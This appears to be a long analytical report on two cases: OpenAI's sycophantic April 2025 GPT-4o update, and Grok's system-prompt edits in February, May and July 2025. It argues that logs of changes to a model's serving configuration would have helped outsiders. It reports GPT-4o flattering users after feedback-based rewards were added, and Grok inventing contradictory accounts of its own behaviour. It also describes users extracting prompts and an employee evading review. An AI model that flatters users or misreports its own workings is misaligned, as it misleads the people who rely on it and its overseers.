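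For the April version, OpenAI combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer by a weighted average of two ratings, the primary signal and user feedback:

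| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback | Score with 30% feedback | Score with 40% feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores higher as long as feedback counts for less than a third of the total. Above that, training reinforces the flattering answer, although neither rating has changed. Over many rounds of training, even a slight preference for flattering answers can make the model flatter users habitually.

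OpenAI called its account of the cause an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

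It isn't clear how new the feedback signal was. In its April 29 post, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of shaping its models. Three days later, it said the April update had introduced the signal. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the data as a reward for the first time, since it had been collecting the data for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI had used the data differently before.

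### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release. These evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, so a chatbot that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad decision could pass them.

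The company then ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users a new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidates and tested a handful of them this way. One version, which came to be called HH internally, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

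An A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault, because a test that measures approval will usually show an improvement if training has taught the model to win approval. According to Nolan, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested at the time that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison but become unbearable when they are everywhere. That would explain why testers liked the model even though it annoyed the public.

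Only human experts raised doubts. OpenAI has them chat with each candidate model in what it calls vibe checks, and some reported that the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective impressions against the update's good numbers. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which their article places before the launch. Both accounts can be true if the team's discussion never became a formal finding, but OpenAI's version makes the problem sound harder to foresee than it was. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy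 in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

### A short announcement

OpenAI announced the update publicly. On April 25, Altman wrote on X that the company had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) covered it the same day. An entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* with the same date lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive.

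Users could not tell from any of this what to expect. The Decoder remarked that there was, as usual, no official changelog. BGR called the update a "mysterious" upgrade and asked how OpenAI had improved the model and by what measure. In the post-mortem, OpenAI agreed with much of the criticism. It said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. The update was public knowledge within about a day, but the announcement did not mention its most important effect.

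This was partly a familiar problem. In August 2024, OpenAI had told users in a release note that it would like to describe exactly how a new GPT-4o differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research question. When the March 2025 update came out, Willison, in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that its release notes amounted to a single tweet. (OpenAI later added a longer entry for March.)

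On May 2, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed. It has reported some minor changes of the kind that companies often leave out. On May 12 it reported a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions, intended to make the model call the image generator when a user wanted a picture, and in March 2026 it reported an update to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe".

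OpenAI was late to record other changes in the notes. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after the promise, it reported that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, and its monitoring had then detected an increase in content flags. The notes have no separate entry for the deployment. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two settings, and it told users 25 days later, on February 4.

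The January change also accidentally lowered a third setting. OpenAI can't announce a change its staff don't know they made, even if its promise to do so is sincere. Software that automatically logged every new value would have recorded the lower value on January 10.

### The prompt that took the blame

For several days, many people believed that a bad system prompt had caused the flattery. The belief started with Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who announced the first fix on April 28 and wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as quoted by VentureBeat (2025).

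OpenAI didn't publish the old or the new text. Willison asked whether anybody had extracted both, and the well-known jailbreaker pliny had. *ChatGPT_4o_04-25-2025.txt* (pliny, 2025) contains the full prompt, saved on the Friday evening of the rollout. CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), part of a public collection of extracted prompts, has the old and new versions of the passage that changed. Its timestamp is 14:52 US Eastern time on April 28, less than a day after OpenAI made the edit.

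| Subject | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Try to match the user's vibe" | "Engage warmly yet honestly" |
| Praise | No instruction | "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
| Manner | Natural conversation, genuine curiosity | Directness, professionalism, "grounded honesty" |
| Follow-up question | "very simple", one at most unless the user asks for more | "general", with the same limit |

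Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, initially presented the old prompt text as the cause. On April 30 he wrote that he had decided to believe this because there had been no denial. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it was much older than the update. The phrase was already in the prompt on March 27, four weeks before the rollout.

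OpenAI released a retrained model, with new weights, on April 24 and 25. The only prompt change it has dated to those five days is the patch on Sunday night. The system-message explanation nevertheless persisted after OpenAI corrected it. Glitchwire describes the April 25 change as an edit to the system message. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written in July by former US government technologists, lists the explanation in McLaughlin's statement among the causes without mentioning that OpenAI had since ruled out the suspected phrase.

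The instruction to imitate the user's tone can't explain a sudden change in late April, because the same phrase was in the March version's prompt. McLaughlin may still have been right that the prompt had bad effects. Such an instruction could well make a flattering model worse, and OpenAI thought the new wording would mitigate much of the damage. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that a prompt couldn't fully undo the problem because fine-tuning had put the flattery into the weights.

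OpenAI kept the patch to the system prompt after it restored the earlier weights. *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025) contains a prompt extracted on May 6 that still had the instruction to engage "warmly yet honestly". ChatGPT gave a generic reply, then invented instructions, then a shortened copy, before it produced the full text. *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (Zei33, 2026) contains a copy dated September 27, 2025, that lacks the sentence. If both copies are accurate and come from the same version of the product, OpenAI removed the sentence between those dates.

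The label "Personality: v2" appears in all these copies, from before the patch, after it and in September. As with the name "GPT-4o", OpenAI kept the label but changed what it referred to.

### Which version came back?

OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the previous version of GPT-4o but didn't name that version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the Times, identify it as GG, the version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, instead names an earlier snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The Times account is more likely because it explains why OpenAI chose that version. The March version was better at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

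GG had been in service when people complained about flattery on April 21, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic versions. OpenAI had removed the worst version and restored one that also had the problem. Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us*, published about two weeks after the update, found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

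Reporters could do little to check the rollback. CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought the reporter was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. This sensible answer could have come from the November version, the March version or even the withdrawn one with the patched prompt. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

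There is better evidence about GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that it did significantly better in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

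OpenAI also analyzed a sample of conversations after the GPT-5 release. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. We can't tell from this figure whether the chatbot caused or worsened these conditions. None of these studies measures how often a model praises a bad business plan, so they are only indirect evidence about sycophancy. They support the narrower conclusion that GPT-5 handles people in distress better than GPT-4o did. Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold. By early 2026 OpenAI was again making ChatGPT's default personality more conversational, this time by changing GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt.

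### What a log would have recorded

The April update changed parts of the serving configuration that any reasonable log would cover. The likely entries are these:

| Date in 2025 | Component | Digest-only log | Added by a readable log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Weights, for a small share of users | Several new digests, one for each candidate | Nothing |
| April 24 to 25 | Weights, for a growing share of users | HH's digest | Nothing |
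| Late on April 27 | System prompt | A new digest | The wording about flattery |
| April 28 to 29 | Weights, first for free users and then for paying ones | The earlier digest again | Nothing |

The main entry would have appeared on Thursday, a day before Altman's post, so it could have given at most a day's warning, and possibly none if the log had a 24-hour merge delay. Entries for the A/B tests could have given earlier warning, since HH must have been in use before April 24. OpenAI hasn't disclosed when those tests began, so the warning could have been days or weeks.

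Outsiders would have had trouble using a log, because it would have listed a handful of candidates without showing which one OpenAI would choose. Testers also can't choose to be in an A/B test. If a candidate goes to 5 percent of users at random, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 volunteers gets it, and raising that chance to 90 percent takes 45 volunteers. The volunteers would still have to work out from the answers which of them had the new model.

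The entry for the weights would have been unreadable in both kinds of log. HH's digest would have looked no more alarming than GG's, and nobody could have inferred from it that the model flattered people or that it had changed more than it had in March.

The digest couldn't have revealed the new reward either, because a reward signal shapes the weights during training and isn't part of the serving configuration. If the provider had added a field describing the training, it might have helped. Specialists would have recognized the significance of an entry such as "Added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data." As DeepLearning.AI's article recalls, Anthropic had found in 2022 that training on human feedback doesn't remove sycophancy and may encourage models to keep it. But a field for known side effects would have been blank, because OpenAI hadn't measured sycophancy and didn't expect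 the problem.

Defenders of logging could reply that a date is enough, because people who know the weights changed on Thursday can test the model that day instead of waiting for screenshots of strange replies. In this case they would have had a good idea of what to test, since complaints about flattery were already circulating. Georgetown Law's brief cites two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic.

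That reply is fairly strong, but it assumes that outsiders could run tests at scale. Neowin reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT and not through the API, but The Decoder wrote that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If Neowin was right, testers would have had to put each question to the app, where saved memories and the system prompt also affect the answer. They would also have had to persuade OpenAI, which had already overruled its own testers, though public ridicule had persuaded it by Sunday.

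A log would have been more useful for finding the cause. On April 28, readers could have seen that the weights had changed four days earlier and that the prompt had changed only the night before. If there was no other prompt entry around April 24, they could have ruled out the theory that blamed the prompt's line about the user's vibe from the start. A digest-only log is enough for this because it shows which component changed and when. With a readable log, nobody would have had to extract the patch from a chatbot that invents instructions when asked for them.

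The log could also have proved the rollback. If the April 29 digest matched the one from March 27, OpenAI had restored GG. If it matched the digest of gpt-4o-2024-11-20, DeepLearning.AI was right. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, so an accidental match between different weights is not a realistic worry. Paying customers could have checked on Tuesday whether the rollback had reached them, instead of relying on the estimate "hopefully later today".

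This proof works only if the log is enforced. Otherwise, the matching digest shows only which file OpenAI claimed to be using. The provider must also hash the weights in a fixed format, because the same numbers saved in a different file layout produce a different digest, which would make a genuine rollback look like another new model. Even then, a match would have covered only the weights. The prompt kept its new text, so ChatGPT on April 30 still differed from ChatGPT on April 23. GG was also sycophantic, so customers could have verified the rollback and still been using a sycophantic model.

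In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model". A configuration log would have shown which days the model changed, but learning how its behavior differed would still have required testing.

### Version records as evidence in court

Lawyers have more reason than most users to find out which model gave which answer, because families have sued OpenAI over deaths and injuries they attribute to GPT-4o. By mid-2026 the company faced at least 18 related cases consolidated in California state court, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

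The dates of these cases don't always fit the April update, though commentators sometimes mention them together. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). OpenAI began to roll out HH 13 days later, so its general release cannot have contributed to his death. Lawdragon (2026), in a profile of the family's lawyer, notes that the rollback came less than three weeks after Raine's death. The version in general service during his last two weeks was the one from March 27, which followed the January 29 version.

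In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, his parents object to GPT-4o as OpenAI launched it in 2024, so their case doesn't depend on the April update. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Other plaintiffs also treat GPT-4o as a single product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) calls it "the defective product at issue", without giving a date. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes Alice Carrier's death to deliberate design decisions in GPT-4o.

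This is a sensible way to plead if the alleged defect was present from the start. Fortune (2025) describes a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI loosened safety guardrails and squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch before Google. If a court accepts that, it may not matter which of the later versions someone used. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, a weakness that may have affected many versions.

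Some plaintiffs do compare versions. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died in July 2025, contrast GPT-4o with the ChatGPT he used in October 2023, before GPT-4o existed. Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o* recounts that the older chatbot told him it was just a computer program without feelings. By the time of his death, ChatGPT was telling him that it loved him. PPC Land reports that the chat logs in another case, over the death of a 19-year-old, run from April 2023 to the morning he died. Those logs must cover several models and many updates.

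Two conversations can differ because of the user's own messages, saved memories or the length of the chat, even if no update has occurred. To test whether an update caused the difference, an expert would want to run the same conversation many times on both the old and new versions, with the system prompt from the right day. A readable log would show which prompt and weights were in use at each timestamp. For conversations after OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to other models in September 2025, the expert would also need routing records.

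The expert would also need the weights, and a digest can't recreate them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, four months before the Carrier family's complaint. The plaintiffs therefore depend on OpenAI to have kept the old versions and to produce the right ones. The expert could hash the file OpenAI produced and compare the result with the digest logged on the day of the conversation. OpenAI could use the same method to show that it had produced the correct file.

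Even with a public log, A/B tests would remain a difficulty. The log would show that 5 percent of users had a candidate version on a given day, but it couldn't list them without violating their privacy. Raine's last conversations took place within weeks of the HH launch, and OpenAI hasn't published the dates of the tests or the names of all the candidates. His parents' lawyers would need the company's private record of which version answered his account to rule out that he was in a test group.

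## Grok in February and May 2025: edits to the system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own app and an account on X, Elon Musk's social network. Anyone on X can tag the account under a post and get a public reply. Twice in the first half of 2025, xAI blamed strange answers on a change that somebody had made to Grok's system prompt without permission. The February edit told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May edit, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and television. This is a conspiracy theory about attacks on white farmers, and a South African court had rejected it that February, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

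According to xAI, a few words of English in the system prompt caused both Grok episodes. People can read such text directly, unlike the weights that caused the flattery in GPT-4o.

### How one sentence reaches every answer

The model computes each new token from text that includes the system prompt. When an employee saves a new version of the prompt and the servers load it, the next request includes it. The weights stay the same, but the new input changes the scores of the candidate tokens.

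Suppose that halfway through a reply about baseball, the token that would begin a digression about South Africa has a 0.1 percent chance of coming next. If a new instruction raises that token's score by 5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, then at a temperature of 1 its odds grow by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and its chance rises to 13 percent. If the instruction raises the score by 10 instead, the chance rises to 96 percent.

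This speed makes the prompt a convenient place for repairs. OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt in one night in April 2025, while restoring the old weights took about a day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a review by Drew Breunig, who found many such "hotfixes" in the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude. One adds that Trump is president, a fact too recent for Claude's training data. xAI also patched its prompt in February, after Grok 3 named Trump when users asked who deserved the death penalty. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the company added an instruction not to comment on such cases while it looked for the cause.

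An edit that takes minutes can also skip the tests that a new model would go through. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models sometimes react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions (*Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*).

### February: a line about sources

xAI had released Grok 3 only days before the first edit came to light. On Saturday, February 22, The Decoder collected answers in which the new model called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation. Over the same weekend, users who asked about misinformation with the "Think" setting on saw something odd in the working that Grok displays before its answer. It mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reproduced this once.

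According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, a user known as Wyatt Walls found and posted screenshots of the instruction "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." His post, which Latin Times (2025) dates to February 23, placed the line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. Finding the line took no special skill. eWeek describes a user who got it in a list after asking Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when answering who spread the most disinformation on X.

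By Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. That day Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed on X that the instruction had existed and said the company had reverted it once people pointed it out. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*), and that Musk had not been involved.

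Nobody outside xAI knows when the line was added. Grok 3 was only about a week old, so the line can't have affected it for longer than that. If The Decoder's examples from Saturday came from the unedited prompt, the line probably went undetected for about a day.

Babuschkin wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should", and said he was glad that the prompts were open. He had a point, because within a weekend users obtained the exact sentence, a co-founder confirmed it, and the company removed it. By contrast, OpenAI took four weeks to say anything about the lazy GPT-4 in 2023, and then gave no cause.

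The line also applied only to search results on one topic, so ordinary users would rarely have encountered its effect. An answer that left out Musk and Trump would have looked merely cautious. Without seeing the line's text, critics could only have suspected that Grok's answers were skewed to protect its owner.

xAI had not published the prompt. It was "open" in the sense that Grok would usually repeat it if asked, although The Decoder pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to keep the text from accidentally appearing in answers. A prompt extracted this way shows only the wording at the time of asking, so users could prove that the line existed but not when it was added or how many answers it had affected.

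xAI's account of the approval was also unclear. Babuschkin wrote that the employee had asked nobody for confirmation, but The Decoder reports that xAI missed the change during the review before a larger update went live. Perhaps a reviewer waved through a long list of edits without reading them all. That would be a different failure from an employee who avoided review, and it calls for a different remedy.

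Two months later, on April 13, The Decoder reported that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the main spreaders of misinformation on X and now said the largest source was hard to identify. xAI said the prompt had not changed, and The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities. When someone called for transparency about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

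Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the new answer. They have separate weights, so a change in something they share, such as the search tool or a filter, would be a simpler explanation than fine-tuning, though fine-tuning is possible. A change in what people were posting on X could also explain it. Readable prompts can't show which explanation is right, because they cover only one component of the serving configuration.

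### May: seven hours before the first report

xAI dates the second edit to about 3:15 AM "PST" on Wednesday, May 14. California was on daylight time in May, so the company presumably meant 10:15 UTC. Read literally, PST would make it 11:15.

The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the New York Times, with first documenting the behavior. Hip-Hop Wired's *Elon Musk's Far-Right Tendencies Exposed By His AI Bot* links to his post on X. The ID number in the link shows when he posted it, because all but the last 22 binary digits of an X ID count the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Toler's ID gives 17:29 UTC, or 10:29 AM in California. If both times are right, the detection gap was 7 hours and 14 minutes.

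The time the replies began is less certain than xAI's statement suggests. On May 14, Axios mentioned screenshots of similar replies from "the past few days" but couldn't verify them. NBC News reviewed several days of Grok's posts and counted more than 20 irrelevant replies about South Africa, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With 'White Genocide' Rants*. NBC News Clone's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok brings up South African 'white genocide' claims*, an unofficial rewrite of the NBC report, says the review began with Tuesday's posts but doesn't give the time of the earliest example, so all the replies NBC counted could have come after the edit.

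According to the same rewrite, most of Grok's replies at the time did not mention South Africa. This is consistent with an edit to the system prompt, since a sentence in the prompt can be included with every request without affecting every reply. It is also consistent with an edit that xAI's servers applied to only some requests.

The behavior stopped on Wednesday, after a few hours of public attention. 404 Media describes it as lasting all afternoon and then fading, and Newsday (2025) also dates the fixes to Wednesday. Toler wrote that X had "fixed it" and asked people to stop testing Grok in his thread (PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025)). xAI never published the hour when the behavior stopped. Many of the replies were deleted, including two that Axios described but that were no longer visible on X when it wrote its article, so much of the evidence now consists of screenshots.

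xAI ignored reporters' questions until late on Thursday, when it posted an explanation about 40 hours after the edit. By then outsiders had largely worked out the kind of cause. The investor Paul Graham wrote that it looked like a bug from a recently applied patch. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make.

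His argument is good but not conclusive. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to unrelated questions, by amplifying a concept inside the model, without a special prompt. Riedl therefore thought that xAI might have done something similar or fine-tuned Grok badly. Better evidence for the prompt is the speed of the change and Grok's behavior in long exchanges, where it apologized for going off topic and then immediately returned to South Africa. A sentence in the system prompt would have this effect, because the model receives it again with every message.

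### What xAI disclosed

The company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full, says that the edit directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It also admits that somebody circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. It promises three measures:

- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public can comment on every change
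- extra checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review
- a team that watches Grok's answers around the clock and responds to problems that automated systems miss.

xAI did not publish the sentence, name the person or explain how they had got around review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. VentureBeat could not tell whether the edit was a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or an experiment that went wrong. The Register's *Whodunit?* (2025) suggested somebody trying to please Musk, or a rebel trying to embarrass him.

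The missing wording of the edit matters more than the name of the person who made it, because the wording would show whether the edit was meant for every conversation. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same talking points when she sent Grok a photo from a dog show. She told Newsday that somebody had probably hard-coded the response and made a mistake that caused it to come up more often than intended. If she is right, the intended version would have affected only answers to questions about South Africa, and it might have stayed in place for months.

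A configuration log might also have explained another reply. On Thursday, after the fixes, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews and said that political motives might have distorted the number. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this answer to the unauthorized edit as well. Yet the prompt that xAI put on GitHub the same day included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. That instruction, which xAI evidently approved of, could have produced the answer even without the edit. The published prompt shows that the instruction was there on Thursday, but not whether it was older than the edit.

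### Grok as a witness

Many reporters asked Grok what had happened, and its answers were incompatible:

| Asked by | Cause, according to Grok |
|---|---|
| CNBC, Wednesday | It "appears" that somebody had instructed it |
| CNBC, Thursday | Nobody had programmed it to promote such claims |
| Fortune | An instruction from its creators at xAI |
| Mediaite | A fine-tuning update that gave the topic too much weight |
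| Straight Arrow News | A fault in its training data |

The CNBC answers come from NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). The other answers come from Nolan and Smith's *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (2025), Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) and Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa*.

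A chatbot has no record of its own training and can't look up earlier versions of its prompt, so it writes a plausible explanation from whatever text it has. Grok's Wednesday reply to CNBC cited posts on X and news reports about its behavior, so it was partly repeating the public's guesses. After xAI posted its statement, Grok told a user that a rogue employee had changed its prompts, which agreed with the company's account but added no evidence for it.

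The most detailed version came from the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, who got Grok to print what it presented as its instructions, which were to accept the narrative of white genocide "as real" and to reflect this view even in answers to unrelated questions. Such instructions would explain the behavior very well, but the text would also match the behavior if Grok had invented it to fit complaints it had read. xAI never confirmed the text. Users had extracted the February line in much the same way, but people could rely on that line because Babuschkin confirmed it was genuine.

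### What a log would have recorded

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change goes live | Unknown, but within about a week of discovery | May 14, about 10:15 UTC, according to xAI |
| Log entry | Just before the change, in an enforced log | Just before the change, in an enforced log |
| First public report | Weekend of February 22 and 23 | May 14, 17:29 UTC |
| Provider's explanation | February 23 | Late on May 15, California time |
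| Fix | By the morning of February 23 | May 14, at an unpublished hour |

Any reasonable log would cover the system prompt, so even a digest-only log should have had an entry for each edit. In February, that entry would have given the missing start date. In May, it would have shown that the prompt of the bot on X changed at 10:15 UTC. If the log had no entry for the weights around that time, readers could have dismissed Grok's stories about fine-tuning and training data, along with Riedl's alternatives. They could also have checked whether anything changed on Tuesday. A second entry with the earlier digest would have proved that xAI had restored the old prompt, and when. The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Register that when a model suddenly behaves differently, the cause may be the model itself or a deliberate change by its owners. Digests alone would often be enough to distinguish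 the two.

The log entries would have given little warning, because a new digest at 3:15 in the morning would not have shown whether an employee had corrected a typo or inserted propaganda.

Digests could have provided a partial test of whether Tufekci's text was genuine. Anyone with a copy of the prompt from before the edit could have inserted the alleged instruction at each line break, hashed the results and compared them with the log. A prompt of 100 lines would have taken about 100 attempts. A match would have proved the text genuine, but failing to find one would have proved little.

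A readable log would have contained the sentence, and this is the clearest case so far in which someone could have understood an entry before seeing its effects. At 10:15 UTC it was early morning in California but 12:15 in Johannesburg, and a simple program could have sent the changed line to journalists there, giving them up to seven hours' warning. In February, xAI removed the line about Musk and Trump within hours of its publication, which suggests that it would have acted on complaints in May.

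All of this depends on a short merge delay. With a 24-hour delay, the May entry might have appeared at 10:15 UTC on Thursday, after the bot had returned to normal. The entry would still have helped explain the episode while xAI was not answering questions.

The files on GitHub are a step toward a readable log. Readers can compare two versions of a prompt line by line, which would have exposed the February edit without anyone questioning Grok. But the owner of a repository can rewrite its history, and readers cannot confirm that the servers use the published file. In July 2025, Grok received instructions that were not in the published prompts.

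### Would the editor have bypassed the log too?

The person who edited Grok's prompt in May circumvented xAI's review process, and would also have circumvented a log that relied on the provider to make the entries. If a release procedure writes the entry, anyone who avoids the procedure avoids the entry. For a while, such a log would have been worse than no log, because it would have shown an unchanged prompt while Grok was writing about South Africa, and people might have blamed the model's weights instead.

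With an enforced log, the server would refuse any prompt that came without an inclusion proof, so the editor at 3:15 AM would have had to make a public entry for the change to take effect. A signed promise of a later entry, which browsers accept for certificates, would not be enough, because the bot misbehaved for less than a day and the entry could have appeared after it stopped.

A server that requires only a log entry will load any prompt edit that somebody has logged. To stop a lone employee, it would also have to require a second person's signature. That rule could delay the withdrawal of a harmful prompt at night, when few people are awake. The company could allow emergency edits with one signature and mark them as such in the log, so readers would also know which entries to look at first.

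An employee with enough access could still switch off the check or add the sentence in code that runs after it. But if the log also relies on signed evidence from the hardware, auditors would see that the approved code is no longer running. The employee would need to control more systems than the prompt file and would risk leaving more traces. An enforced log can't rule out a conspiracy among the people who run the servers, but xAI described a much simpler case, in which an edit bypassed review.

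### What "unauthorized" could mean

The specimen entry at the start of the report has a field for the approver. If approvers sign with a cryptographic key, the field can prove which key holder approved which text, and when. A signed field would have settled the contradiction in February by showing whether a reviewer had missed the line or nobody had reviewed it.

For May, a blank signature field would have supported xAI's statement that somebody had circumvented review. If the field had held a valid signature, xAI would have had to explain whether somebody had stolen a key or an authorized person had approved the edit. In either case, xAI would have needed to publish beforehand how many signatures a prompt change required. Otherwise, it could have decided afterward that one was too few.

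But an "unauthorized" edit may be one that lacks the approval the rules require, or one that goes against the wishes of the people in charge. A blank approval field is evidence only of the first, because it would look the same whether a manager informally asked an employee to change the prompt and skip the paperwork or the employee acted alone. The log therefore could not have confirmed Babuschkin's statement that Musk was not involved in February, or shown whether the people who suspected him in May were right.

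The log could identify whoever made each edit by a role or a numbered key instead of a name. That is enough for most readers, and publishing a junior employee's name during a scandal like this one would invite harassment. Investigators could later ask the company who held a particular key that night and whether the same key was used to sign other edits.

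## Grok in July 2025: code that added instructions missing from the published prompts

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video game character and made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. The company had been publishing Grok's system prompts in a GitHub repository since the "white genocide" episode in May, but at least one of the instructions it later blamed had never appeared in that repository.

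Few providers were as open about their system prompts as xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that six of the eight AI companies it compared that November published no system prompts for their leading models. xAI's repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. It also included the short texts that xAI inserts ahead of developers' own prompts in its API.

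### Sixteen hours of extra instructions

xAI explained the episode late on Friday, July 11. The ID number of one post in its thread gives 11:14 PM in California. By its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the trouble began at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7 (06:00 UTC on Tuesday). An update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives a request, added a set of deprecated instructions to the prompt. Deprecated instructions are ones that developers have retired but not yet deleted.

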